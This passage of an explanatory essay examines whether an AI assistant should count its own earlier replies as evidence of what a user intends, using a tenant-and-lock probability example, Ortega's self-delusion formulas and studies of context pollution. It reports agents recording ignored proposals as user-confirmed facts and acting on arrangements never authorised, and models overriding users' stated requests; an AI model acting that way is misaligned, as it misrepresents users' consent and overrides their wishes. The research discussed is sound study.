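# Should an AI assistant treat its own earlier replies as evidence about what the user wants?

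## How an assistant reads a conversation and judges what a user wants

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that exchange written messages with a person, called the user. Each assistant runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Before the assistant helps with anything sensitive, it has to form some view of why the user wants the help. It can judge only from the conversation, about half of which it wrote itself.

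An assistant's earlier replies are part of the record, and the user's messages often make no sense without them. But the user did not write those replies, which raises the question of whether the assistant may treat them as evidence about what the user wants.

### One text with labels

Each message in a conversation, whether from the user or the assistant, is a turn. The conversation history is all the earlier turns that the model gets as input when it writes its next reply. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, every message has a role, a label for its source. "User" marks what the person typed, and "assistant" marks text "sampled from the language model". Other roles mark instructions from OpenAI, instructions from the developer who built the application, and the output of tools such as a web browser.

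*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes how a conversation is converted into input for a model. Software joins the list of messages into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), often with special markers between them to show who is speaking. For many models, it also adds a final marker that opens the assistant's next turn. The model then continues the sequence one token at a time until the reply is complete. Without that final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model processes the user's messages and the assistant's replies as the same kind of text, and distinguishes them only by the markers and what it learned about them in training.

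The model also doesn't remember writing its earlier replies. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same approach as its default, with the application sending the full history in every request. When a user sends a tenth message, the model receives the eighteen earlier turns with it and processes them as it would any other text.

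Products differ in how they handle conversation history. Anthropic is testing "message threads", which store the conversation on its servers for a short time so that the application sends only what is new. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a memory feature that personalises replies. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

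The role labels aren't entirely reliable either. The application sets the role of each message, and Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Anthropic's recent models don't accept a partly written final reply for the model to finish, but developers can still write any of the earlier ones. OpenAI's reference page *Create a conversation* describes messages in the assistant's role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". That presumption is sound in an ordinary chat, but it fails when the conversation contains an inserted turn, meaning text in the assistant's role that the model did not write.

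### Why the purpose matters

User intent is what the user wants the help for. It matters because a great deal of information is safe in some people's hands and dangerous in others'. OpenAI wants its models to tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for but to refuse tips on getting away with shoplifting, and it concedes that a thief could use the shopkeeper's answer. In another OpenAI example, the assistant should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre when a user simply asks for it. It should decline when a user asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives, even though the formula is in school textbooks.

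A user's purpose can show in the context of a question as well as in its wording. Asking where to buy an everyday object is usually innocent, but if the user has just said that they lost their job and can't pay the rent, the same question may be a sign that they are in danger. OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to the danger first.

An assistant can misjudge what a user wants in two ways, and both are serious. It can help someone who means harm, or it can turn away someone who doesn't, which researchers call over-refusal. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe, and it does not want Claude to refuse a reasonable request over some very unlikely harm or to assume bad intent without need. In the same document, Anthropic says it also does not want Claude to help someone who has clearly shown an intention to hurt others.

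Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, which the company has revised twice since, an assistant should never ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would not settle much anyway, since a person with bad intentions can lie. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants its models to have, starts from the premise that Claude usually cannot verify what people say about themselves. Even so, an unverified reason can make the innocent reading of a request more or less likely.

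### Starting guesses and evidence

In probability theory, a prior is how likely one thinks something is before seeing a new piece of evidence. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same question about which household chemicals are dangerous to combine. A few may intend harm, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident. The share who intend harm is the prior probability that any one of them does, before the assistant reads what that user writes next.

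OpenAI's instruction to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous amounts to starting with a low prior that the user means harm. But what the assistant should do also depends on how much harm the request could cause. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could do harm with them, and considers others fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible damage is small.

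Evidence is anything that should change the starting guess. How much it should change the guess depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the user means harm than if the user does not. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Hobbyists often ask this, so the ratio is close to one and the question should barely change the guess. If a user instead asks how to whittle a knife to kill their sister, the ratio is very large, because harmless people almost never write such a sentence, and Claude should refuse. Anthropic adds that Claude may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user says it was a joke. This seems right because, although the user may have been joking, few harmless people would have typed that sentence.

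In both examples the user wrote the words that moved the guess.

### The tenant and the lock

A tenant asks an assistant how door locks work. The assistant explains what a key does inside the lock, then adds, unprompted, that people can open some locks without a key. The tenant writes, "go on".

The conversation has reached a sensitive subject, and the tenant wants to know more. Someone who read only the summary "user seeks information on opening locks without a key" might think the tenant was planning a burglary. But that summary omits whether the tenant or the assistant raised the subject, which matters in judging what the tenant wants.

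As an invented example, suppose 1,000 tenants ask how locks work, and ten of them want to burgle somebody else's flat. Suppose first that the assistant answers only that question. Five of the ten would-be burglars and 45 of the other 990 tenants then ask how to open a lock without a key. This is an unprompted request, meaning one for something the assistant had not offered or mentioned. A would-be burglar is eleven times as likely as another tenant to make it. Five of the 50 people who make it are would-be burglars, so the request raises the probability that a tenant is one from 1% to 10%.

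Suppose instead that the assistant brings up keyless opening with all 1,000 users. People often say "Go on" when someone mentions an interesting fact, so say that nine of the ten burglars write it, and 792 of the 990 others. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1. Burglars make up nine of the 801 people who said yes, or about 1.1%, compared with 1% of all the users. This reply is an accepted offer, meaning that the user said yes to something the assistant proposed, and here it provides almost no evidence of bad intent.

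Real ratios would depend on how the assistant made the offer. If it had listed six things it could explain next and the tenant had chosen the locks, that choice would reveal more than a bare "go on" does. In either case, the evidence is the tenant's response, because the offer came from the assistant.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction between outputs that somebody asked for and outputs that Claude produced on its own judgment, and generally holds the unrequested ones to a higher standard. The remark about keyless opening was unrequested. A full explanation after "go on" would count as requested, but only because the assistant had suggested the request. A rule applied to one message at a time will not account for that suggestion.

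### What an earlier reply can do

The assistant's remark can play three different roles in what follows, and much of the confusion about the tenant comes from treating those roles as one.

An assistant's earlier reply can be evidence about the user. In the lock case it is very poor evidence, because the tenant neither wrote the reply nor asked for it.

An assistant's earlier reply can serve as context for understanding the user's next words. If the user writes "go on", the assistant may not know what to continue, or may continue the wrong thing, unless it can see what it just said. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and had a language model sort the users' follow-up messages. About 36% of them could be understood on their own. Among those that could not was a message from a user who had asked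 for references and then wrote only that the second one was not working, which nobody could act on without seeing the assistant's list.

When Huang and colleagues replaced all the assistant's earlier replies with a placeholder and kept the user's messages, the quality of the next answer fell only modestly. It fell a lot when they deleted the whole history. So the user's own messages contain more of the context than one might expect. However, these conversations were about topics like mathematics, coding and creative writing, and the study measured answer quality. If a placeholder replaces an offer, the user's short "yes" to it loses its meaning, and a safety judgment may depend on knowing what the user agreed to.

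A model's earlier replies also influence its next one, whether or not they contain any information about the user, because the model writes by continuing the existing text. Huang and colleagues found that errors and habits of style carry over from reply to reply, which they call context pollution. Anthropic used this influence to test how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. Newer models took over partway through real conversations that users had held with older Claude models, which had sometimes responded less appropriately. Anthropic says this is hard because the model "reads this prior dialogue as its own" and tries to stay consistent with it. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

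The spread is so wide that the pull can hardly be an unavoidable result of predicting text, and training can evidently weaken it. It is harder to tell how much of the failure came from the old replies, because Anthropic doesn't report rerunning the same conversations with better replies in place of the old ones.

The model's earlier mention of keyless opening could affect how it answers the tenant in two opposite ways. It may give a full explanation that it would never have given to a direct question. Or it may become guarded because the conversation now seems faintly criminal, though the tenant has only been polite about a digression.

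### Seeing everything, and testifying to oneself

There are two intuitions about what a good judge of intent should do with all this, and they pull against each other.

One view is that an assistant judging what a user wants should consider the whole conversation, including its own replies. The course of a conversation can show what no single message does. Anthropic worries about users who split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent, and an assistant that ignored its own replies would be easier to fool this way. It would also misread many ordinary users, since the meaning of "yes", "the second one" or "go on" depends on what the assistant said before.

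An assistant judging what a user wants should not count its own words as the user's testimony. Suppose a detective suggests a detail to a witness, gets a nod, and writes down that the witness volunteered it. The notes are complete but misleading, because they attribute the detective's suggestion to the witness. Theorists of causation use the do-operator to distinguish events one brought about from events one observed. An assistant makes the detective's mistake when it raises a sensitive topic itself and then takes that topic's presence in the history as a sign of what the user is after.

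The two are compatible in principle. One can use the remark about keyless opening to find out what "go on" refers to, while counting the tenant's yes as weak evidence and the remark itself as none. A person could do this by writing the evidence in a notebook before replying, but a language model has no separate place where it must record the evidence before it writes. It has to work out what the user meant, estimate the user's purpose and produce the next word in the same pass over the same text, and next-word prediction doesn't by itself require the model to keep those tasks separate.

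## What a reply can and cannot reveal about the user who received it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses probability theory to give an exact description of self-delusion, the error a model makes when it treats its own action as evidence about the world. The paper is about systems that learn to act by imitating experts, but an assistant that infers user intent from a conversation can make the same error. The paper's remedy gives a fairly precise answer to how much an earlier reply should count as evidence of what the user wants.

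### The prize and the frog

One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and opens it every time. A model learns from recordings of many such games. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

The gap does no harm while the model only observes the expert. Before the expert moves, the model assigns each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there, since the expert would not have opened it otherwise.

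Then the model plays the game itself. With no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1. In the recordings an opened box always held the prize, so the model now predicts with certainty that box 1 does too. It would have made the same prediction about box 2 if it had picked that one. The correct probability is still one half, because the model's choice, unlike the expert's, did not depend on where the prize was and so gives no information about its location.

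The model has confused conditioning (updating a belief on something observed) with intervention (treating an action as one's own doing). An intervention has its usual effects but is not evidence of its usual causes. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a lawn sprinkler whose running time depends on the season. Someone who finds the sprinkler running learns something about the time of year, but someone who switches it on does not, although the pavement gets slippery in both cases.

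Ortega and colleagues write the two ways of updating side by side. Conditioning on one's own action gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and treating the action as an intervention gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

θ (theta) is the hidden fact, which in the game is the box that holds the prize. The action is a, and o is the observation that follows. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". P(θ) is the prior. P(a | θ) is how probable the action would be if θ were true, going by the recordings, and P(o | θ, a) is how probable the observation would be given both θ and a. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one works out the right-hand side for each possible θ and then scales the results to add up to one. The do-operator, do(a), marks the action as an intervention.

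The formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ). If the model chooses to open box 1, this factor is 1 for "the prize is in box 1" and 0 for "the prize is in box 2", so multiplying by it rules out box 2 before anyone looks inside. Without it, the probability of each stays at one half until the box is open.

There is a mathematical reason for dropping the factor. A player who doesn't know where the prize is will open box 1 with the same probability wherever it is. For such a player the true P(a | θ) is the same for every θ, so it cancels in the scaling. The model goes wrong when it uses the expert's P(a | θ) for a choice the expert did not make. As Ortega and colleagues put it, one can learn only from the effects of one's actions.

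In the box game the delusion ends as soon as the frog appears, but it can also survive contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a player with five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the recordings picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitating model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one other machine, to a third. But if the model also treats its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by six, because the expert picked the best machine six times as often as each of the others. Together, the two updates double the odds after a loss. In one run the model pulled a bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won five times. When the simulation treated past choices as interventions, all three runs moved towards the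 best machine.

### The lock, with numbers

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models. The hidden θ can be a person's intention or emotional state, the words the model generates are actions, and the words the user types are observations. For an assistant judging what a user wants, θ is the user's intent, a is the assistant's reply, and o is the user's response to it.

Suppose again that the user is a tenant, with new invented numbers. The hidden fact is whether the tenant is planning a burglary, and the prior probability that they are is 5%. Their first message asks how hard it would be to get past the lock on an ordinary flat door. The message is evidence about the tenant because the tenant wrote it, and would-be burglars are three times as likely as other tenants to send it. It raises the odds that the tenant is planning a burglary from 5:95 to 15:95, a probability of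 13.6%.

The assistant answers the question, then adds that burglars open many such locks without a key, often while the residents are away, and offers to explain how. In the model's training text, people who wrote this way often knew things about the other person that the text doesn't include. A locksmith, for instance, can see the customer. So suppose that in that text such remarks are four times as common when the other person is planning a burglary.

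An assistant that conditions on its own reply multiplies the odds of a burglary by four, to 60:95. This raises the probability from 13.6% to 38.7%, even though the tenant has typed nothing more. If the assistant treats its reply as an intervention, the probability stays at 13.6%.

We can check the second answer by counting people. Suppose 2,200 tenants send that first message, and 300 of them are would-be burglars. The assistant sees only the message, which is the same every time. Whether it makes the alarming remark to all 2,200 or to a random half of them, would-be burglars make up 13.6% of the people who read it. To raise that share to 38.7%, the assistant would have to make the remark to would-be burglars more often than to the others, and it can't tell them apart.

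Suppose 90% of would-be burglars accept the offer, and so do 60% of the other tenants, who are curious or worried about their own door. If the tenant accepts, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability of a would-be burglar rises to 19.1%. In a second version, the assistant answers the question and stops, and 30% of would-be burglars and 2% of the others then ask, unprompted, how to open the lock without a key. If the tenant asks this, the ratio is 15 and the probability rises to 70.3%.

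| After the first message | Would-be burglars (of 300) | Other tenants (of 1,900) | Probability of a planned burglary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the assistant's offer | 270 | 1,140 | 19.1% |
| Declines the offer | 30 | 760 | 3.8% |
| Asks unprompted | 90 | 38 | 70.3% |
| Has no offer and does not ask | 210 | 1,862 | 10.1% |

The difference between 19.1% and 70.3% comes entirely from the assistant's preceding reply. The reply has no factor of its own in the formula, but it appears in P(o | θ, a), the probability of the user's response given the user's intent and the reply. So the reply is not evidence of intent by itself, but it determines how much evidence the user's response provides.

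The tenant has only asked one question about locks and said "go on". If the assistant counts its own remark as evidence along with that reply, it estimates a 48.6% chance of a burglary.

### Why a yes is usually weak evidence

What people choose is evidence of what they want, and its strength depends on what else they could have chosen. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies this to people who teach robots. If a person could have corrected the robot but turned it off instead, the decision not to correct it is informative too. An unprompted request is stronger evidence than accepting an offer, because the user picked the topic from everything they could have typed, rather than choosing only between yes, no and changing the subject.

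Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, build a planning method on this idea for assistants that suggest edits or designs. After each suggestion, the assistant updates its belief about the user only on the user's response, given the suggestion, which is the intervention formula in another notation. They show that a response reveals little when it was almost certain in advance, and that the suggestions that reveal the most about how large a change the user can evaluate are ones the user is more likely to reject than accept. Their results come from mathematics and simulated users, so the effect sizes may not carry over to people, but the point about near-certain responses holds for any response that fits the formula. It also explains the second row of the table, where most tenants accept the offer, so accepting it raises the probability of a burglary by about 5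 points, while declining it lowers the probability by almost 10.

An accepted offer can still be strong evidence. Suppose the assistant had offered to help work out which neighbours were away, and that half of would-be burglars would accept but only one in 200 other users would. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the probability that the user is a would-be burglar rises to 94%. The assistant is to blame for making a terrible offer, but the yes is strong evidence because almost all harmless users would have turned it down. The strength of the evidence depends on how many harmless users would have said yes to those particular words.

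It can also be hard to tell whether a user has said yes at all. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals that assistants made in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Users accepted 41.3% of the proposals only implicitly and did not take up 24.3%. A tenant who ignores the offer and asks about rent has given neither of the answers in the table. If the assistant read that message as consent, it would be making up both the user's answer and how much that answer counts as evidence.

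### What the writer of the reply could see

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* why a learner may leave out its own actions when inferring a hidden fact. Those actions depend on the fact only through the history, which the learner can see, so they add no information about the fact once the learner has accounted for the history.

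That reason does not always hold, which suggests that who wrote a reply is only a rough guide to whether it should count as evidence of what the user wants. The better test is whether the writer knew something about the user that the current reader cannot see.

A long conversation is the obvious case. Suppose the tenant wrote early on that they were locked out of their own flat. Say that 30% of harmless tenants write this, and 10% of would-be burglars write it as a lie. Given that message, the probability of a burglary falls from 13.6% to 5%. Later the application trims the history to make it fit, removing the tenant's message but keeping a reply that begins "Since you're locked out of your own flat".

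That reply is now evidence, because it depends on a message the model can no longer see. It should count for a little less than the message itself, since the assistant may have misread the tenant or made the detail up. If the assistant always acknowledges such a message, and writes the same words in 5% of conversations where nobody sent one, the reply lowers the probability to 6.4%. Treating the reply as an intervention and ignoring it would leave the probability at 13.6%, which is too suspicious of the tenant. A reply is also evidence if it drew on a stored memory or a document that is no longer in the input.

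If the tenant's message is still there, however, counting the reply as well means counting one statement twice. If the assistant restates the message as "You want to know how to get past a locked door," the restatement may sound more sinister than the question did, but it adds no information about the tenant. An assistant that gives both the message and its own paraphrase a ratio of 3 arrives at 32.1% instead of 13.6%. A paraphrase can remind a reader of a message they had overlooked, but the reader should then base any change in the estimate on the message itself.

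Some turns in the assistant's role come from another writer. If a human support agent who had spoken to the tenant on the phone wrote one, that agent may have known things that aren't in the text, in which case the reply should be treated like an expert's choice in the box game. If another language model wrote the turn from the same messages, the turn gives no more information about the tenant than the assistant's own reply would. If the user wrote the turn, it should be treated as the user's own act. The formula treats these cases differently, so a model needs a way to tell them apart.

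Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion does little damage when the observations are enough to settle the hidden fact. If a user's own messages have brought the probability of harmful intent to 99%, wrongly multiplying the odds by four raises it only to 99.7%. The error is much larger when the messages are ambiguous and the model can't gather more information, which is the case in most conversations where an assistant has to judge intent carefully.

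The other exception is when there is no hidden confounder, a fact missing from the record that influenced both the expert's actions and what followed. If a model had learned only from help-desk workers who knew nothing about their customers beyond the typed messages, the workers' replies would depend on those messages alone. P(a | θ) would then be the same for every θ given the messages, and conditioning would give the same answer as intervening. Ordinary text from books and the web does have hidden confounders, because its writers know things about their friends, patients and customers that the text leaves out.

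The rule also assumes that the hidden fact was settled before the assistant acted. Ortega and colleagues note that if the action comes first and influences the fact, an intervention does change what one should believe. The alarming remark cannot reveal what the tenant had in mind on arrival, but it could, in rare cases, give the tenant an idea. An assistant that worries about this is asking how its reply affected the user, and it can't answer that by being more suspicious of the tenant's first message.

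### Later replies to the argument

Swamy and colleagues extended the slot-machine problem from 20 rounds to 2,000. In some settings, the learner that conditioned on its own choices did as well as the expert. In others, it picked a machine at random and stayed with it, so it was right only one time in five. A small change in how reliable the expert or the feedback was could switch the learner between these outcomes. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the delusion persists when the false evidence from each choice outweighs the true evidence from its result. The learner that treated its choices as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

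*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to chatbots, in which a model is unsure who wrote a research paper. It guesses "Maxwell", and that guess becomes part of the input for predicting the next word. The model then continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author, because in the human writing it learned from, people who named an author had usually looked it up.

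To measure the effect, they built a game with a padlock of 15 switches. The first ten switches always had the same correct setting, while the last five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. A small model trained on the expert's games learned to predict that the lock would be open after the final switch, even when it had guessed the settings itself. Further training on games it had played itself mostly taught it to recognize when it did not know the settings. Its score on a measure of delusion (the gap between its predicted and the true chance that the lock was open) fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

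Douglas and colleagues argue that a bigger model, or more recordings of the same kind, would not remove the delusion, because even a perfect predictor of the expert has it. They add that today's assistants are already trained on their own outputs, which should reduce the delusion. That seems plausible, but they tested it only in small games. They also describe a related failure, where the hidden fact is what kind of agent is acting. A model can treat its own moves as evidence that the player is weak, and then predict more weak moves.

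Other theorists object that an agent's actions are sometimes evidence about the world, and that a rational agent should use that evidence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Their central case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Each copy does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Since the copies reason alike, one copy's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the other will cooperate too. An agent that treated its choice as a pure intervention would ignore this evidence and betray the other copy.

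The argument is sound for twins, but a human user is not the assistant's twin. The tenant's plans come from a process unlike the one that produced the assistant's remark about locks, so the remark is not evidence of those plans. If the user were another AI agent running on the same model, the assistant's own inclinations would be some guide to what that agent would do.

The lock example doesn't depend on which side is right about the twins either, because self-delusion comes from a false account of how the remark came to be written. An agent that updates on its own actions, but correctly takes into account that it wrote the remark without knowing the tenant's purpose, also ends up at 13.6%, because assistants without that knowledge are no more likely to make the remark to burglars than to anyone else.

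There is some reason to doubt that an agent would keep to the true account without help. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an idealised learner that looks for one set of rules to explain both its actions and its observations, so each action shifts its beliefs. They prove that some sequences of actions prevent it from learning even an environment that just returns each action. However, they had to assume that an adversary picks the actions, and it is not known whether the learner's own choices would ever cause this failure. A standard adjustment to the learner's probabilities also lets it learn any environment that involves no chance.

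At least one current proposal for safer AI also uses Ortega's distinction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, describes a system that treats its own published predictions as interventions. It would also store most text as a claim by a particular source, recording "source S asserted X" where an ordinary model's data contains only X. In the tenant's case, it would record that the assistant had mentioned keyless opening, which is accurate and does not implicate the tenant. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this labelling but have not yet supplied a method.

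### Whether language models make the mistake

Seeing its own earlier answer can raise a model's confidence even when that answer contains no new information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or masked. With the first answer masked and no outside advice, the model's confidence almost exactly matched that of an ideal reasoner. With the answer visible, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all conditions, the model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could.

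GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept answers they could see. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers presented a wrong answer to a very easy question as the model's own, it corrected the answer about three times in four. But the cause may not be the one Ortega and colleagues describe, since training could also have taught these models consistency for its own sake.

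Larger models are less prone to the crudest version of the problem, which is copying whatever choice appears most often. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave models a slot-machine game with a history of random choices in which one choice recurred many times. A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) picked the most frequent choice 96% of the time, whether or not it had paid. The 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time and mostly picked whatever had paid best so far. This doesn't contradict Douglas and colleagues, because a larger model can stop copying frequent choices and still draw the wrong conclusion about where a choice came from.

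Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on user intent. In their test conversations, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as turning down all future sales pitches on the user's behalf. In one version the user agrees, in another the user moves on without responding, and in a third the assistant never makes the proposal. Weeks later a sales pitch arrives. The researchers gave the full history to four small recent models. The models carried out the arrangement 23 to 44 percentage points more often when the user had ignored the proposal than when the assistant had never made it, although the user had authorised nothing in either version.

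Memory can make the error permanent. Chen and colleagues also tested two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which store notes for later conversations. When the agents stored proposals that users had ignored, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. A model that reads such a note months later has no dialogue to check it against. Under the rule for trimmed histories, it should give the note some weight as the only surviving trace of what the user said, even though the user said nothing about the proposal.

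## How an assistant's earlier replies shape its later ones

The clearest measurements of how much a model relies on its own earlier replies come from tasks such as fixing code and solving school mathematics problems. Researchers can check the answers to these tasks, so they can change the conversation history, run the last message again and see whether the answer gets better or worse. They can't check a model's reading of a user's motives as easily, but the model makes the same kind of mistake in both cases when it treats its own guess as something the user said.

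### How much of the history a model needs

Huang and colleagues replaced the assistant's replies with a placeholder and also tried other ways of shortening the history. They used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM. From the second exchange on, four models answered each user message, once with the full history and once with each reduced version. The models ranged from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

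GPT-5 then did a blind comparison of each answer with the one written from the full history. It chose a winner or a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 comparisons by hand and reached the same verdict on more than nine in ten.

The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. "About as well" includes small deficits that the researchers considered negligible.

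| What the model saw besides the latest message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Each model often did better with its own summary than with the full history. The summaries made the typical answer about a quarter shorter, because the models spent less time repeating earlier material. In one conversation, a user asked for a new function, and the model with the full history returned a reworked version of an earlier one.

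Leaving out the assistant's earlier replies did the most harm on follow-up messages, where answers written without them won only about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. A third of all user messages referred back to something without saying what to change, as in "And does George like it too?" Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, which a model can often act on from the user's messages alone. The rest stood alone, and the earlier replies made little difference to how well they were answered.

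A judge that reads the assistant's old replies might be swayed by them too. When Huang and colleagues showed the judge, GPT-5, only the user's messages as background, the answers written without old replies often did about as well as the others. The old replies in the main experiment also came from the original chats, not from the models being tested. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, two of the models did at least as well without them, while Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better answers with them. So models do benefit from their own earlier replies, but less than the usual practice of keeping them all would suggest.

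Two equally good answers can still lead the user to do different things. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, Tannenbaum (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer the last message of 180 conversations three times: once with the whole conversation, once with the last message alone, and once with the last message and a summary of at most 160 words. A second model judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. Answers with and without the conversation differed that much in 44.7% of cases, after weighting to match the source collections. Answers based on the summary differed that much from the full-conversation answers in 30.8% of cases, although the judge rated them almost exactly as satisfying.

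Some of that 30.8% is probably chance. The model wrote one answer per version, and Tannenbaum did not measure how often two answers to the same full conversation would differ. He also removed the user's and the assistant's earlier turns together, so his figures can't separate their effects. He does suggest that a summary could wrongly turn the assistant's suggestions into settled facts, which bears on user intent. Chen and colleagues saw agents do this, storing ignored proposals as things the user had confirmed.

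### Mistakes that carry over

In one of Huang and colleagues' conversations, a user asked for code to draw a chart with UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 wrote code that used a distance measure called Jaccard. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, an alternative method. With its earlier replies in the context, GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard setting in the new code, where Huang and colleagues say it causes a bug. Without those replies, it wrote standard t-SNE code.

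This is context pollution, and it is fairly common. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, flagged it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%). The flagged replies came from 59 of the 150 conversations. The most common type, with 39 cases, was "intent override", where the model sticks to the task or assumptions of an earlier reply although the user has asked for something else. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to reflect on its explanation of Python functions, and it wrote the tutorial again.

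Huang and colleagues tested whether long histories alone caused the problem by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. They did this for the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, and the problem disappeared in every case. This rules out length as the main cause, but it doesn't show that a model is influenced more by its own words than by other text, because the replacement also removed the mistakes that could have carried over. A stricter test would put the same mistake in a user's message or a quoted document and check whether it carried over as easily.

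One answer in that experiment does hint that the assistant's role matters. When given the unrelated text, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", although it hadn't written any of them.

### Guesses that the model keeps

People often explain what they want a piece at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user says only in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting.

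In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering six kinds of task, fifteen models scored on average 39% lower when they got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. Models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the problem. Scores on a model's best attempts at a task fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

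How well a conversation goes seems to depend a lot on when the model first offers a full answer. In the mathematics and coding tasks, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when it did so in the first fifth and 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think early answers contain guesses about things the user hasn't said yet, and that the model keeps building on those guesses after the user has supplied the facts. Answer length fits this account. On three of the four tasks where they measured it, answers grew with each new attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a complete instruction.

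The timing figures show only a correlation, since the problems that models tend to answer early may also be harder. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of earlier replies more directly on 103 of the same mathematics problems. Removing the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy, as one would expect if those replies had caused some of the loss.

One of those problems shows how earlier replies can lead to a wrong answer. The user says that John has an 80-foot tree, and over the next four messages explains that he can use 80% of it, cuts it into four-foot logs, makes five planks from each log and sells each plank for $1.20. After the first message, Qwen3-4B assumed the tree was a cylinder ten inches across and calculated its volume. It kept using that volume in later replies and concluded that John would earn $97.80. When its earlier replies were left out, it divided up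 the tree's length instead and got the right answer, $96.

### A history full of errors

A wrong guess can mislead a model because later steps use it. Errors in the history also do harm even when the next step doesn't depend on them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier assistant turns themselves to control how many totals were wrong.

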